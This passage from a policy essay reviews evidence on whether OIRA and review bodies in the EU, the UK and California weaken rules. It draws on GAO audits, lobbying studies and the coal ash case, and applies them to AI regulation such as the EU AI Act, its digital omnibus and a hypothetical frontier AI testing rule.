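The drift matters much less if the duty scales with capability. For example, a rule could require each developer to test its most capable model before release, using methods suited to what that model can do. That requirement would fit just as well after a 120-day review. OIRA's review would also cause only part of the drift. If the whole process took two years, the best models would gain 28 points, about a sixth of that during a single 120-day review. The department could update a threshold between the proposed and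 the final rule, but during the final review it would need OIRA to allow a late change.

Even a duty that scales with capability starts four months late, and a rule that applies only before release would never cover models released during the delay. If a developer published a model's weights in those months, anyone could download them, and a later rule could not recall the downloaded copies.

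## What reviewers change in the text of rules

OIRA's log records that a draft changed during review, but not whether the change was a minor edit or the removal of its main requirement. Researchers have looked for better measures, most of which capture how much reviewers change. Critics of review claim that the changes weaken rules, but extensive changes do not establish that.

### What auditors found in 85 files

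The most detailed audit of actual changes is GAO's *OMB's Role in Reviews of Agencies' Draft Rules* (2003). OIRA's database listed about 400 drafts as changed, returned or withdrawn between July 2001 and June 2002. The auditors read the files on the 85 from nine health, safety and environmental agencies and interviewed officials at OIRA and the agencies.

OIRA significantly affected 25 of the 85 drafts. It returned seven, asked an agency to withdraw one, and suggested changes to the requirements or estimates in the other 17, including 14 from the EPA. For another 34 drafts, it mostly asked agencies to explain something better or invite comments on an issue. For 20, it suggested small edits or nothing at all. Review therefore significantly altered 17 (24%) of the 71 drafts that the log listed as changed.

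The sample is limited because it leaves out drafts that OIRA cleared unchanged and covers John Graham's first year in charge, when OIRA was unusually strict. The files were also poor, and agencies had clearly identified the changes made after submission for only about 45% of the rules. OSHA told the auditors that it kept such information out of its public file so that it would not become part of the record in a lawsuit.

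Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, used the audit to check whether review made rules stricter or weaker. Of the EPA rules, six had provisions removed or delayed, four moved toward cheaper alternatives, and three had their estimates revised. None became stricter. David Driesen, a law professor, examined the same rules in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?* (2006) and concluded that OIRA never pushed an agency to go further than it wanted, even where benefits far exceeded costs.

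If reviewers were as likely to strengthen a rule as to weaken it, ten changes would all go in the same direction about once in 500 times. These ten changes are not independent, since one office made them in one year, mostly for the same reasons. Still, they are fairly strong evidence that OIRA weakened the EPA's rules in that period.

GAO's evidence that OIRA made the rules worse is weaker. One of the ten rules concerned power plants that draw in cooling water. OIRA suggested letting plants choose measures suited to their own site, as the electric industry had also asked. GAO reports that this approach had somewhat lower expected benefits than the EPA's but much lower costs, so its net benefits were much larger. A researcher who codes whether changes weaken or strengthen a rule has to count this one as weakening it, even though an economist who trusts the estimates would consider it a correction.

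Another change removed manganese from a list of hazardous constituents in waste, after steelmakers and a chemical company had lobbied OIRA against listing it. Outside parties had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25 rules, and in seven of those cases OIRA's suggestions resembled theirs. The auditors could not tell whether the contacts had influenced OIRA.

### Counting changed rules

Other researchers have used OIRA's log, which is crude but covers thousands of reviews. Steven Croley (2003) compared rules that attracted meetings with rules that did not, mainly in the 1990s. According to Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), he found that most lobbied rules changed during review but did not conclude that lobbying caused the changes. Balla, Deets and Maltzman (2011) also found little evidence that lobbying OIRA generally changes rules.

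The Center for Progressive Reform drew a stronger conclusion from the same kind of data. Between October 2001 and June 2011, OIRA changed 84% of the EPA's rules and 65% of other agencies'. It was 29% more likely to change rules that were discussed at a meeting. Of the 5,759 outsiders who attended, 65% represented industry and 12% public interest groups. The data on meetings seem sound, since *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) checked a random sample of them before using them. The rules in that paper's own set had from 0 to 47 meetings each, with a median of 0, so lobbyists concentrate on a few rules.

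The Center's change rates cannsupport its description of OIRA as a "one-way ratchet" that only ever weakens rules, because the rates would be the same if OIRA had strengthened every draft it changed. The link between meetings and changes is also ambiguous, because lobbyists choose expensive and disputed rules, which reviewers would probably examine closely anyway.

The rates are more useful for estimating how often review matters. The EPA accounted for 11% of reviews, so the overall change rate was about 67%. If roughly 24% of changed drafts changed significantly, as in GAO's sample, review significantly altered about 16% of all drafts. This estimate could be too high, because GAO studied a year of strict review and heavily contested agencies, or too low, because it omits changes OIRA made before agencies formally submitted their drafts. *A Place for Agency Expertise* (Wagner, 2015) reports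 that GAO's 2009 follow-up found significant changes in about 30% of the rules it examined.

Lisa Bressman and Michael Vandenbergh (2006) surveyed former political appointees at the EPA, who described pressure from many White House offices, of which OIRA was only one. Appointees know about phone calls that were never recorded, but these appointees all came from a single agency, one whose drafts OIRA had edited. The Union of Concerned Scientists also surveyed EPA employees in 2007. Nearly 100 of the 1,586 who replied (about 6%) reported interference by OMB that hindered the agency's scientific integrity, although many of the others may never have worked on a rule that OMB reviewed.

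### Comparing drafts by software

Haeder and Yackee measured how much the text of rules changes during OIRA review. Of 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, interest groups had lobbied OIRA on 126 (8.3%). For 119 of those, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft the agency submitted for final review with the rule it published, scoring the difference from 0% (identical) to 100% (completely different). The average was 18.4% and the median 11%, so a few heavily rewritten rules pulled the average up.

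They then tested whether lobbying predicted change. They first modeled which of all the rules groups chose to lobby on, then corrected for that choice when explaining the changes. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, or about 12 points for 20 groups. Each meeting attended only by industry was associated with 2.3 points more. Meetings attended only by public interest groups had no statistically significant association with change.

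Haeder and Yackee's figures do not really support their later claim that business is "much more successful" at OIRA than public interest groups. The estimate for public interest groups was larger than the one for industry, at 5.0 points, but its standard error was 3.3, against 0.9 for industry. The data are therefore compatible with public interest groups having no influence, or having more influence per meeting than industry. Industry's clearest advantage is that it attends far more meetings. The Center for Progressive Reform found that OIRA met only with industry in 73% of the reviews that involved meetings.

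In two examples from Haeder and Yackee, the changes matched what the lobbyists wanted. One was a Food and Drug Administration rule that withdrew an exemption for inhalers containing ozone-depleting substances. A company asked for more time for one asthma drug, and the final rule gave it an extra year. The other rule would have limited the discretion of judges who hear Social Security cases. After their union met with OIRA, a mandatory scheduling program became a three-year pilot, and an annual minimum number of cases was dropped. The lobbyists in that case were public employees, so groups other than industry can also get a rule softened.

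Haeder and Yackee's measure doesn't show whether changes weaken or strengthen a rule, a question they leave to later research. They also scored the importance of each rule's changes by hand, on a scale of one to three, and got the same results. They needed this check because the percentage of text changed can badly misrepresent a change in what a rule requires. Suppose OIRA replaced "an outside laboratory" with "the developer" in the Commerce Department's rule on testing AI models. The software would measure almost no change, but companies would now test their own models.

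Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, measured how often comparisons of wording miss substantive changes. They split EPA rules into single obligations and had software rate how similar each proposed obligation was to its final version. Then they read 150 pairs without seeing the ratings and judged whether a company would have to behave differently. The software caught only about half of the changes they judged substantive, because agencies can reverse an obligation and keep most of its words. Haeder and Yackee used a different program, but any method that compares wording alone has this weakness.

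Fan and Yao also found that most revisions between proposal and final rule were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations drew any comment, yet about half of all proposed obligations were revised, so something besides public comments must explain most of the changes. White House review could be a cause, as could the agency's own second thoughts, legal deadlines and fear of lawsuits. The final rules also added 487 obligations and dropped 210, so the process does not seem to consist mostly of deletion, although a count of obligations doesn't measure how demanding each one is.

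Newer tools make this kind of work very cheap. *DOCKET* (2026) used a small language model to match proposed and final obligations in 7,574 rulemakings and label each as the same, modified, removed or added, at a total cost of $28. The model was told to prefer "modified" when unsure, so that category is probably too large. Researchers could add labels for stricter and weaker changes, test them against human readers, and apply them to decades of rules.

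Both of these projects start from the published proposal, which OIRA had already reviewed once. Studying OIRA's edits requires the drafts that agencies submitted to it, but agencies have kept poor records of those drafts.

Wagner closely studied one group of rules, the EPA's national air quality standards. OIRA typically made several dozen changes to each, most of them technical. In at least two rules, the number of required air monitors fell by about 20% during review. The EPA also loosened a standard meant to protect public welfare from ozone, and a federal appeals court later struck it down as poorly supported. That is a counterexample to Graham and Noe's argument that review helps rules survive in court.

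The changes in Wagner's study vary in direction. The EPA had declined to set a welfare standard for nitrogen and sulfur oxides, but it adopted one during review. The new standard repeated the existing health standard, so it required nothing extra. A researcher who counted added provisions would still record this change as strengthening the rule.

### Coal ash

Power plants store coal ash in ponds and landfills, which can leak arsenic and other toxic substances into water. In December 2008, a pond in Kingston, Tennessee, gave way and released about a billion gallons of sludge. The EPA responded by drafting a rule that would have treated coal ash as hazardous waste and required permits that the agency could enforce. It sent the draft to OIRA in October 2009.

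OIRA held dozens of meetings, mostly with industry. Wagner, citing Steinzor's case study, describes extensive rewriting after these meetings. The EPA's June 2010 proposal still included the hazardous-waste plan, but it also included a lighter option that treated the ash as ordinary waste. The lighter option set national standards and left enforcement to states and citizens' lawsuits. The EPA chose it in the final rule, published in 2015.

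This is dilution in the sense of weaker enforcement. OIRA only needed to get a weaker alternative into the proposal alongside the original plan. The EPA could then adopt that alternative without starting again, and opponents of the strict version had an official text to support. A comparison that started from the published proposal would miss OIRA's role, because the EPA would appear to be choosing between two of its own options.

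There is a reasonable case for the lighter rule. Builders use coal ash in concrete, which keeps it out of ponds, and industry argued that a "hazardous" label would deter them. If that was right, the strict rule could have left more ash in storage. Review clearly made the weaker outcome easier to reach, but it is unclear how much of the outcome was due to review. The EPA made its final choice more than four years later, after public comment, and could have kept the strict option.

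A reviewer could treat the AI testing rule the same way. The Commerce Department would propose testing by outside laboratories alongside testing by developers, invite comments on both, and choose between them later. Because both options would be in the proposal, everyone involved could truthfully say that OIRA had not removed anything.

### Evidence that review does not only weaken

A 2014 analysis in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine, compared the estimated costs of 160 final rules from 2012 and 2013 with the estimates in their proposals. The estimate rose for 74 rules, fell for 46 and stayed the same for 40. The increases totaled $35.6 billion and the decreases $13.7 billion. If reviewers mostly removed requirements from rules, more of the estimates would probably have fallen.

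The comparison is weaker evidence against the critics than it appears. OIRA reviews most proposals before agencies publish them, so the starting figure already excluded anything it cut at that stage. Estimates can also rise when the rule hasn't changed. The agency may have learned more, or OIRA may have pressed it to count costs it had left out, as critics accuse OIRA of doing. Independent agencies wrote 49 of the 160 rules, and OIRA did not review those agencies' rules at the time.

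The table shows what each study can say about direction.

| Study | What it examined | Evidence on direction |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Files on 85 drafts, 2001–2002 | Describes individual changes |
| Driesen | The rules that GAO found significantly affected | Yes; none became stricter |
| Croley | OIRA's log and meetings, mainly 1990s | None |
| Bressman and Vandenbergh | Survey of former EPA appointees | Opinions only |
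| Center for Progressive Reform | OIRA's log and meetings, 2001–2011 | None |
| Haeder and Yackee | Text of 119 lobbied rules, 2005–2011 | None, apart from examples |
| Wagner | EPA air quality standards | Individual changes, mostly weaker |
| Cato Institute | Cost estimates for 160 rules, 2012–2013 | Costs only, from proposal to final rule |

Sunstein argues that other agencies are behind much of what people attribute to OIRA. He calls the office a "convener" that collects what those agencies know and passes it to the agency writing the rule. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who worked at the EPA under Obama, replies that OIRA does not disclose who raised which concern, so the agency writing the rule cannot tell who is really in charge. Sunstein's point matters more for assigning blame than for judging central review as a system, since a requirement removed at another department's request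 is still removed during review.

Defenders of review also point to lead in gasoline. In 1985 the EPA cut the lead allowed in leaded gasoline by about 90%, after its economists had estimated benefits far above the costs. The case shows that a strict rule can get through review when its estimated benefits far exceed its costs, but the push for strictness came from the EPA. Bagley and Revesz report that OIRA also cleared the relaxation or repeal of lead standards, on the ground that this would do no significant economic harm.

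The best example of reviewers prompting a rule is the labeling of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. In September 2001, OIRA, which is part of the White House, sent the Food and Drug Administration a public "prompt letter" urging it either to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fat or to explain why it would not. The agency had already proposed the rule, but the letter put real pressure on it and sped up the rule, which it issued in 2003.

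Such letters have been rare. OIRA sent 14 in about four years, while GAO found that OIRA had significantly affected 25 rules in a single year. Some had nothing to do with safety, and one passed on proposals that included ending customers' right to keep their phone number when they change carriers. Driesen wrote that none of the letters sought new health or safety regulation. Bagley and Revesz think this goes too far, since one letter asked OSHA to consider promoting defibrillators in workplaces and another asked for a new crash test. But they agree with Driesen that the letters seldom made rules stricter.

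### Why reviewers would lean one way

Bagley and Revesz argue that review leans toward less regulation because of its design as well as the politics of whoever runs it, mainly because OIRA reviews the rules agencies send it and seldom looks at their failures to act. In two decades, the EPA added only seven substances to its list of hazardous air pollutants, until Congress named 189 in 1990. The EPA also took 12 years to set limits for 23 contaminants in drinking water, and Congress then ordered it to regulate 83 more within three years. OIRA later approved many of the resulting rules, presumably because it thought their benefits justified their costs, but it had not asked for them earlier. Courts seldom make agencies act either, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's decision not to act.

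Bagley and Revesz argue that OIRA checks whether a rule costs too much and rarely whether a stricter one would do more good. It also gives repeals less scrutiny than new rules. In 2002 the EPA made it easier for old power plants and factories to renovate without installing modern pollution controls. The agency said the rule's effects would be below $100 million a year. OIRA asked for a fuller analysis, the EPA replied that it lacked the data, and OIRA did not pursue the matter. Bagley and Revesz add that delay hurts new rules more than repeals, and that OIRA does not have to follow the procedures that bind agencies.

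One-sided review can weaken rules on average even if every change it makes is right. Suppose there are ten rules, and the best strictness for each is 100. Agencies set five at 120 and five at 80. A reviewer that looks only for excess lowers the first five to 100 and leaves the others alone. Average strictness falls from 100 to 90, so rules are now too lax on average. But the average error has also fallen, from 20 to 10. In general, if agencies err equally often in both directions by an average of $d$, a perfect one-sided reviewer leaves

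$$\text{average strictness} = \text{best strictness} - \frac{d}{2}$$

and cuts the average error to $d/2$ as well.

The argument from inaction shows that review lacks a check on too little regulation, not that the country would be better off without review. Bagley and Revesz want to reform review and keep cost-benefit analysis. The result is much worse when the reviewer cannot recognize the best level of regulation. If nobody can put a number on a rule's benefits, a reviewer that looks for excess may cut a rule that was already at the best level. This risk is a serious concern for the AI testing rule.

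Bagley and Revesz find little support for the reply, made by supporters of review, that agencies tend to overregulate and so need a check in only that direction. The companies a rule would burden are usually better organized than the public it would protect, and they can capture an agency, so that it comes to serve their interests. An agency with a different mission, such as the Department of Energy, may lean against regulation even without being captured.

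Michael Livermore and Revesz extend the point about capture in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (2013). They argue that an office that deals with every agency should be harder for one industry to capture, so OIRA could counter capture if it also examined agencies' refusals to act. The prompt letters suggest that OIRA can do this but has seldom made it a priority.

Revesz was running OIRA by 2024, when he said in his lecture *Managing Regulatory Review in the Biden Administration* that centralized review "is not a force for delay or weakening". He described it as an active manager that settles disputes between agencies, anticipates problems before a draft arrives and helps rules withstand hostile courts. He also said that good cost-benefit analysis guards against rules that are too lax as well as too strict.

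In 2006 he had argued that review was not a neutral tool. He may have since learned how the office works from the inside, or run it differently from his predecessors, but he also had an obvious reason to defend it. A count of the edits made under Biden, sorted by whether they strengthened or weakened the rule, would be better evidence than his criticism or his defense.

### How much depends on the President

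OIRA changed 76% of rules under Obama and 64% under George W. Bush, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. In Haeder and Yackee's models, the text of lobbied rules changed by roughly 6 or 7 percentage points less under Bush. The Center concludes that Obama's OIRA was more hostile to regulation, but that follows only if the changes weakened the rules. A simpler explanation is that Obama's agencies sent OIRA more ambitious drafts, which gave reviewers more to change.

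A later study by Haeder and Yackee is more informative because it compares agencies under both Bush and Obama. They classified agencies as liberal, neutral or conservative using expert ratings and a survey of federal executives. Under both presidents, OIRA changed the rules of liberal agencies, such as the EPA, more often and more extensively than those of other agencies. This fits Bagley and Revesz's claim that OIRA's lean persists when the presidency changes party. But the same pattern could appear if OIRA had no lean and focused on complicated and expensive rules, since the EPA writes many of them. Haeder and Yackee say that their results are not conclusive evidence of a deregulatory purpose.

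Reviewers' changes to costly environmental and safety rules probably weaken the rules more often than they strengthen them. Driesen's count, Wagner's cases and the design of review all support this, and there are few exceptions. Nobody has measured whether changes to federal rules in general more often weaken or strengthen them. Review's overall effect on the text is moderate. It significantly alters somewhere between a sixth and a third of drafts, and leaves the requirements of most of the others largely intact.

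The President probably has much more influence over what agencies submit than over the direction of OIRA's edits. OIRA reported $211.8 billion in cost savings for the first year of Trump's second term. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) argues that an independent party should check how much of this comes from binding changes that matter economically. Even if the full amount is real, much of it presumably comes from repeals that the President ordered rather than from reviewers weakening agencies' drafts. The Center also points out that agencies can change inspections and penalties without changing the text of a rule, and comparing drafts would not detect those changes.

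For frontier AI, who else comments on the draft may matter most. Nearly all the evidence on whether review weakens or strengthens rules comes from pollution rules, where other departments and companies often had the same reason to want lower costs. An AI testing rule would also go to officials responsible for defense and biosecurity, and some of them might ask for a stricter test than the Commerce Department had proposed.

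## Central review in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California

Review systems in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California help to show whether rules get weaker because someone reviews them or because the reviewer answers to a politician. OIRA's record alone cannot separate these explanations because OIRA belongs to the White House. The EU and the UK use panels that judge the evidence for a proposal but have no say over its aims. California's finance department comments on an agency's economic estimates but cannot stop the rule.

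### The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend and adopt them. Before the Commission proposes a major law, the department in charge normally writes an impact assessment describing the problem, the options and their likely effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft assessment. According to the European Commission's *What it does*, the Board has a chair and four other members from inside the Commission and four experts from outside. All nine serve full-time for a single three-year term.

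The Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, the department has to revise the assessment and resubmit it. After a second negative opinion, only a vice-president of the Commission can put the proposal to the other commissioners, who decide whether to go ahead. The Commission publishes the opinions once it adopts the proposal, so the public can see when commissioners have overruled the Board.

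The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejects far more drafts than OIRA, which returned none between January 2017 and January 2026. The yearly figures in the Board's *RSB Annual Report 2023* (2024) add up to 434 impact assessments from 2016 to 2023. The Board gave 165 of them (38%) a negative first opinion, and only nine a second negative opinion. A first rejection therefore usually means some months of rewriting for the department and seldom threatens the proposal. Departments don't seem to have learned to avoid a first rejection, since the rate was 42% in both 2016 and 2023.

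The Board's effect on proposals is less clear. In *Meet the critics*, Senninger and Blom-Hansen (2021) used machine learning to analyze 673 opinions and compared almost 100 draft and final proposals. They concluded that the Board is an "active watchdog" whose opinions departments take seriously. This shows that the Board has influence, but it does not show whether the Board weakens proposals, because a department can take an opinion seriously by making a law weaker, stricter or just better explained.

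Pircher (2023), in *The EU's Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, is much more critical. She argues that the Board has a de facto veto, that second negative opinions delay laws, and that its structure and priorities may favor business. Her main example is a directive on companies' responsibility for harm in their supply chains. The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the campaign group LobbyControl commissioned the study, which relies on seven interviews and on laws already in dispute. It makes a reasonable case that the Board can delay social legislation, but cannot show that the Board weakens laws on average.

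The Board can also be critical of measures that industry might welcome. The Cloud and AI Development Act would expand Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) rejected its impact assessment twice, partly because the benefits looked overestimated, and approved a third version submitted on April 30. The Board also called the claimed ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible". This suggests that it wasn't only seeking less regulation, although an office with that aim might have objected to the new procurement rules.

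### The AI Act before the Board

The Commission department in charge of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, submitted its draft impact assessment on November 18, 2020. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) gave it a negative opinion. The Board found that the draft did not clearly explain how the Act would interact with a planned law on liability, and that it focused on the legal form of the options at the expense of their content. The draft also did not settle whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market. The Board asked for firm reasons for banning the four chosen practices and a clear definition of the "high-risk" systems that would face the most duties.

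In its seven requests, the Board never asked specifically whether stricter duties would prevent more harm. The closest was a request for alternatives to the proposed bans, high-risk list and duties, which could have led to stricter or looser rules. Two of the others were largely about costs and burdens. This is a mild version of the lean against regulation that Bagley and Revesz describe at OIRA.

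The department resubmitted the assessment on February 23, 2021, and the Board approved it a month later. The Board noted substantial changes, including a clearer account of the options and of how the Act would fit with other initiatives. Its main remaining complaint was that the cost figures had no clear justification or sources.

These were changes to the analysis, and neither opinion mentions the department dropping a requirement. The first draft and the proposal that the Commission published in April 2021 both banned four practices. Officials could have narrowed a ban without changing the number, so this is only weak evidence that the law was not weakened.

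The two rounds of review took 124 days, and the Board had the draft for about 55 of them. The full 124 days were about 9% of the time from first submission to the Act's entry into force on August 1, 2024.

The Board also approved an assessment that quantified none of the benefits. Its summary tables list four benefits, including fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, and mark each as "not quantifiable" or "not directly quantifiable". The assessment did quantify costs, such as €6,000 to €7,000 per application for initial compliance. Reviewers can evidently approve a precautionary law without a monetary estimate of the harm it prevents. But the Board kept questioning the costs to the end, perhaps because only the costs had figures to check.

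### Duties for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier AI. The Council and Parliament added them later, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and the two reached a deal in December 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024).

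Every provider of such a model has to document it, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" also have to evaluate them, test them against adversarial attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes these duties and the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that helps companies meet them. The duties are the EU's closest equivalent to the Commerce Department's imaginary testing rule. The definition of systemic risk refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the set of models it covers can change as models improve.

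These duties seem to have become law without a full impact assessment. The Board reviews only what the Commission drafts. Parliament and the Council have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments when they consider it necessary, and the Council set up a procedure for this in 2017. But nobody has ever asked to use that procedure, according to the Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026). The Commission can also extend its own assessment when a proposal changes a lot. Commission staff later confirmed that the original assessment did not cover another late addition, a duty on companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it.

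The EU's main frontier AI rules never went through central review. This probably made them easier to pass, but it also left them without an official account of the harm they should prevent. Supporters could have used such an account when the Commission reopened the Act.

The Commission can also adjust the criteria for systemic-risk models through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers the law gives it. Delegated and implementing acts are the nearest EU equivalent of the American rules that OIRA reviews. The EU published 741 of them in 2025, and none had an impact assessment. Most were routine, but it seems the Commission could update a frontier AI threshold without waiting for the Board.

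### The digital omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for systems built into products. They cover tools such as those that screen job applicants, grade exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission made no separate impact assessment, saying the changes were "technical in nature". The Board therefore had no assessment to review.

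The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when technical standards became available, with a final deadline for each group of systems. Parliament and the Council instead made those deadlines the fixed dates, as the technology industry group CCIA Europe had proposed. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) lists the dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied.

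| Duty | Who introduced it | Full impact assessment | Treatment in the omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Commission | Yes | Delayed 16 months |
| High-risk systems in products | Commission | Yes | Delayed 12 months |
| Staff understanding of AI | Parliament and Council | No | Commission proposed ending the duty on companies |
| General-purpose models | Parliament and Council | Apparently none | No delay; in force since August 2025 |

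The high-risk rules were delayed even though the Board had reviewed them, while the rules for general-purpose models took effect without that review. Readiness explains this difference better than Board review does. The code of practice for general-purpose models was available before those duties began, but the standards for high-risk systems were late and some countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

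That was also the best argument for the delay. If companies had to comply before they knew what the rules required, they might spend a lot of money on the wrong things. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing such problems but opposed several of the other changes.

In place of an impact assessment, the Commission published a paper by its staff, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). It estimates that waiting for standards would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year. The staff started from the 2021 estimates of €100 million to €500 million for compliance and about €100 million for verification, and assumed that both would be 34% higher without standards:

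$$0.34 \times (100\text{ to }500 + 100) = 68\text{ to }204 \text{ million euros}$$

The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had joined a voluntary AI program. A fifth expected costs to rise by over 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% a rise of 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The staff do not show how they averaged these answers, but one way to get 34% is to count the top group at 80%, the next two at the midpoints of their ranges, and those who gave no figure at zero.

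$$0.20 \times 80 + 0.133 \times 65 + 0.267 \times 35 \approx 34$$

Leaving out the companies that gave no figure would raise the average to 57% and the savings to between €113 million and €340 million. The estimate may therefore be too low, although companies that want a delay have a reason to exaggerate its benefits.

The staff did not quantify the protection people would lose during the delay. They acknowledged that the delay could postpone gains for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate. On safety, they wrote that the amendments would not change the Act's expected effect, because its scope and requirements stayed the same. But if the requirements prevent injuries, starting them 12 to 16 months late will let some of those injuries happen.

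The treatment of staff training is even more one-sided. Ending the training duty would save an estimated €222.75 million a year, about half of the highest estimate of total savings. Nobody had estimated the duty's benefits when Parliament and the Council added it, and the staff did not estimate them when they proposed ending it.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other civil society groups, calls the omnibus a "rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". That is fair for the high-risk rules, but the final text also made the Act stricter in one respect. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

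Like the digital omnibus, many recent EU proposals had no impact assessment. The Council reports that none of the first ten omnibus packages had one, and that in 2025 only 38 of 116 ordinary legislative proposals (33%) did, compared with an average of 47% since 2014. *The omnibus for simplification process*, by RegWatchEurope, a network of national scrutiny bodies, examined the first six packages and found that the papers published in place of assessments mostly estimated how much the packages would reduce the burden on companies.

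RegWatchEurope also reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in a case about the first omnibus, which reopened the supply-chain directive that Pircher discusses. Commission departments had 24 hours to comment on the draft, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening, although the Commission's own rules provide for at least ten working days. Courts are unlikely to enforce such standards. On the day the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, the EU's General Court repeated in a case brought by Amazon that lawmakers do not always need an impact assessment.

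The EU evidence suggests that political leaders can weaken safeguards without central review, and may find it easier that way. National leaders had called for simplification three times in 2025 before the Commission proposed the digital omnibus. If the Board had reviewed the package, it might have asked how delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules would harm the public. Even a purely procedural review could have mattered by slowing the omnibus. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply automatically on August 2, 2026, so they would have taken effect, at least for a time, if the omnibus had come a week later. The review of the AI Act itself had taken about four months.

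### The United Kingdom's Regulatory Policy Committee

The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee has even less power than the Board. Its members are economists and other experts from business and universities, whom the government appoints through open competition, according to its *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025*. They judge the evidence behind a proposed regulation and can give a department's assessment a red rating, which means it is "not fit for purpose". Ministers take the rating into account but can still go ahead with the regulation.

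The Regulatory Policy Committee seems willing to criticize powerful departments. Its *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments. Weak or very weak ratings made up 35% of the Home Office's total and 32% of the Department for Business and Trade's, the worst results in government. The Department for Business and Trade sponsors the Committee, so the department's poor marks are a good sign of the Committee's independence.

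There is little evidence about what this criticism achieves. Ratings measure the quality of an assessment, so better ratings over time would not show that the regulations had become stricter, weaker or more sensible. A useful study would compare what happened to red-rated proposals with what happened to similar proposals that narrowly passed. If ministers usually went ahead with red-rated proposals unchanged, the Committee could hardly be weakening rules or correcting many of them.

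The Regulatory Policy Committee's influence may now be growing and becoming harder to observe. Its *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025) explains that a new framework has moved its scrutiny to an earlier stage, when departments are still choosing between options. The Committee received 77 submissions that year, 27 of them under the new framework. A department that planned to require outside testing of AI models might have to explain early on why developers could not test their own. That is a sensible time to ask, but if the department then chose the lighter option, researchers would have no stricter draft to compare it with.

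The Committee has had little opportunity to show how it would treat a frontier AI law. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain relied instead on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with developers' cooperation.

### California's rules on automated decisions

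California's privacy agency has written rules for companies that use software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The rules cover ordinary automated decisions, and a separate state statute regulates frontier models, so the case bears on frontier AI only by analogy. It is still useful because the agency's estimates and drafts were public and the rules became much narrower.

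California law requires an agency to prepare a detailed economic assessment of any regulation with an impact above $50 million in a year. The Department of Finance comments on the assessment but has no veto. In 2024, the privacy agency estimated that its whole package, which also included cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. Its five-member board knew this figure when it voted that November to begin formal rulemaking.

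The draft covered software that made decisions alone and software that substantially helped a person make them. It also covered profiling for targeted advertising and some uses of personal data to train AI. Over the following months, business groups and some state legislators objected that the rules were too expensive and went beyond the agency's mandate. On April 4, 2025, the board told its staff to narrow the rules. Later that month, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board, welcoming the decision and warning about costs and harm to innovation.

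In May, the board removed the provisions on advertising and AI training and limited the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The staff's estimate of the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules fell from over $800 million to under $150 million, largely because the rules no longer covered most of the businesses they once had. The board adopted the final text in July, and the state office that checks whether regulations are lawful approved it in September. Companies must comply with the automated-decision rules from January 2027.

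Lobbying by companies and legislators best fits the timing of the board's April decision to narrow the rules. The $3.5 billion estimate did not by itself persuade the board, which went ahead after seeing it, but it probably made the lobbying more effective by giving companies and legislators an official figure to quote. The lower estimate was a result of the narrowing, so it cannot have been a cause. Newsom's letter came too late to explain the decision, although he appoints two of the five board members and they may already have known his views.

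Cost estimates can therefore help to weaken a rule even when the office that reviews them cannot block it. An estimate for a frontier AI rule would probably be much less useful to opponents, because the total cost would probably be far lower. California's draft applied to thousands of businesses, while a testing rule for the most capable models would apply to a handful of developers. Those developers would still have plenty of money for lobbying.

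## How cost-benefit analysis handles catastrophes of unknown probability

The Commerce Department could estimate the cost of its AI testing rule by asking the few companies involved what they expect to spend on laboratories and staff. But valuing the harm the rule would prevent requires knowing how likely that harm is, and nobody has measured that probability.

### The calculation step by step

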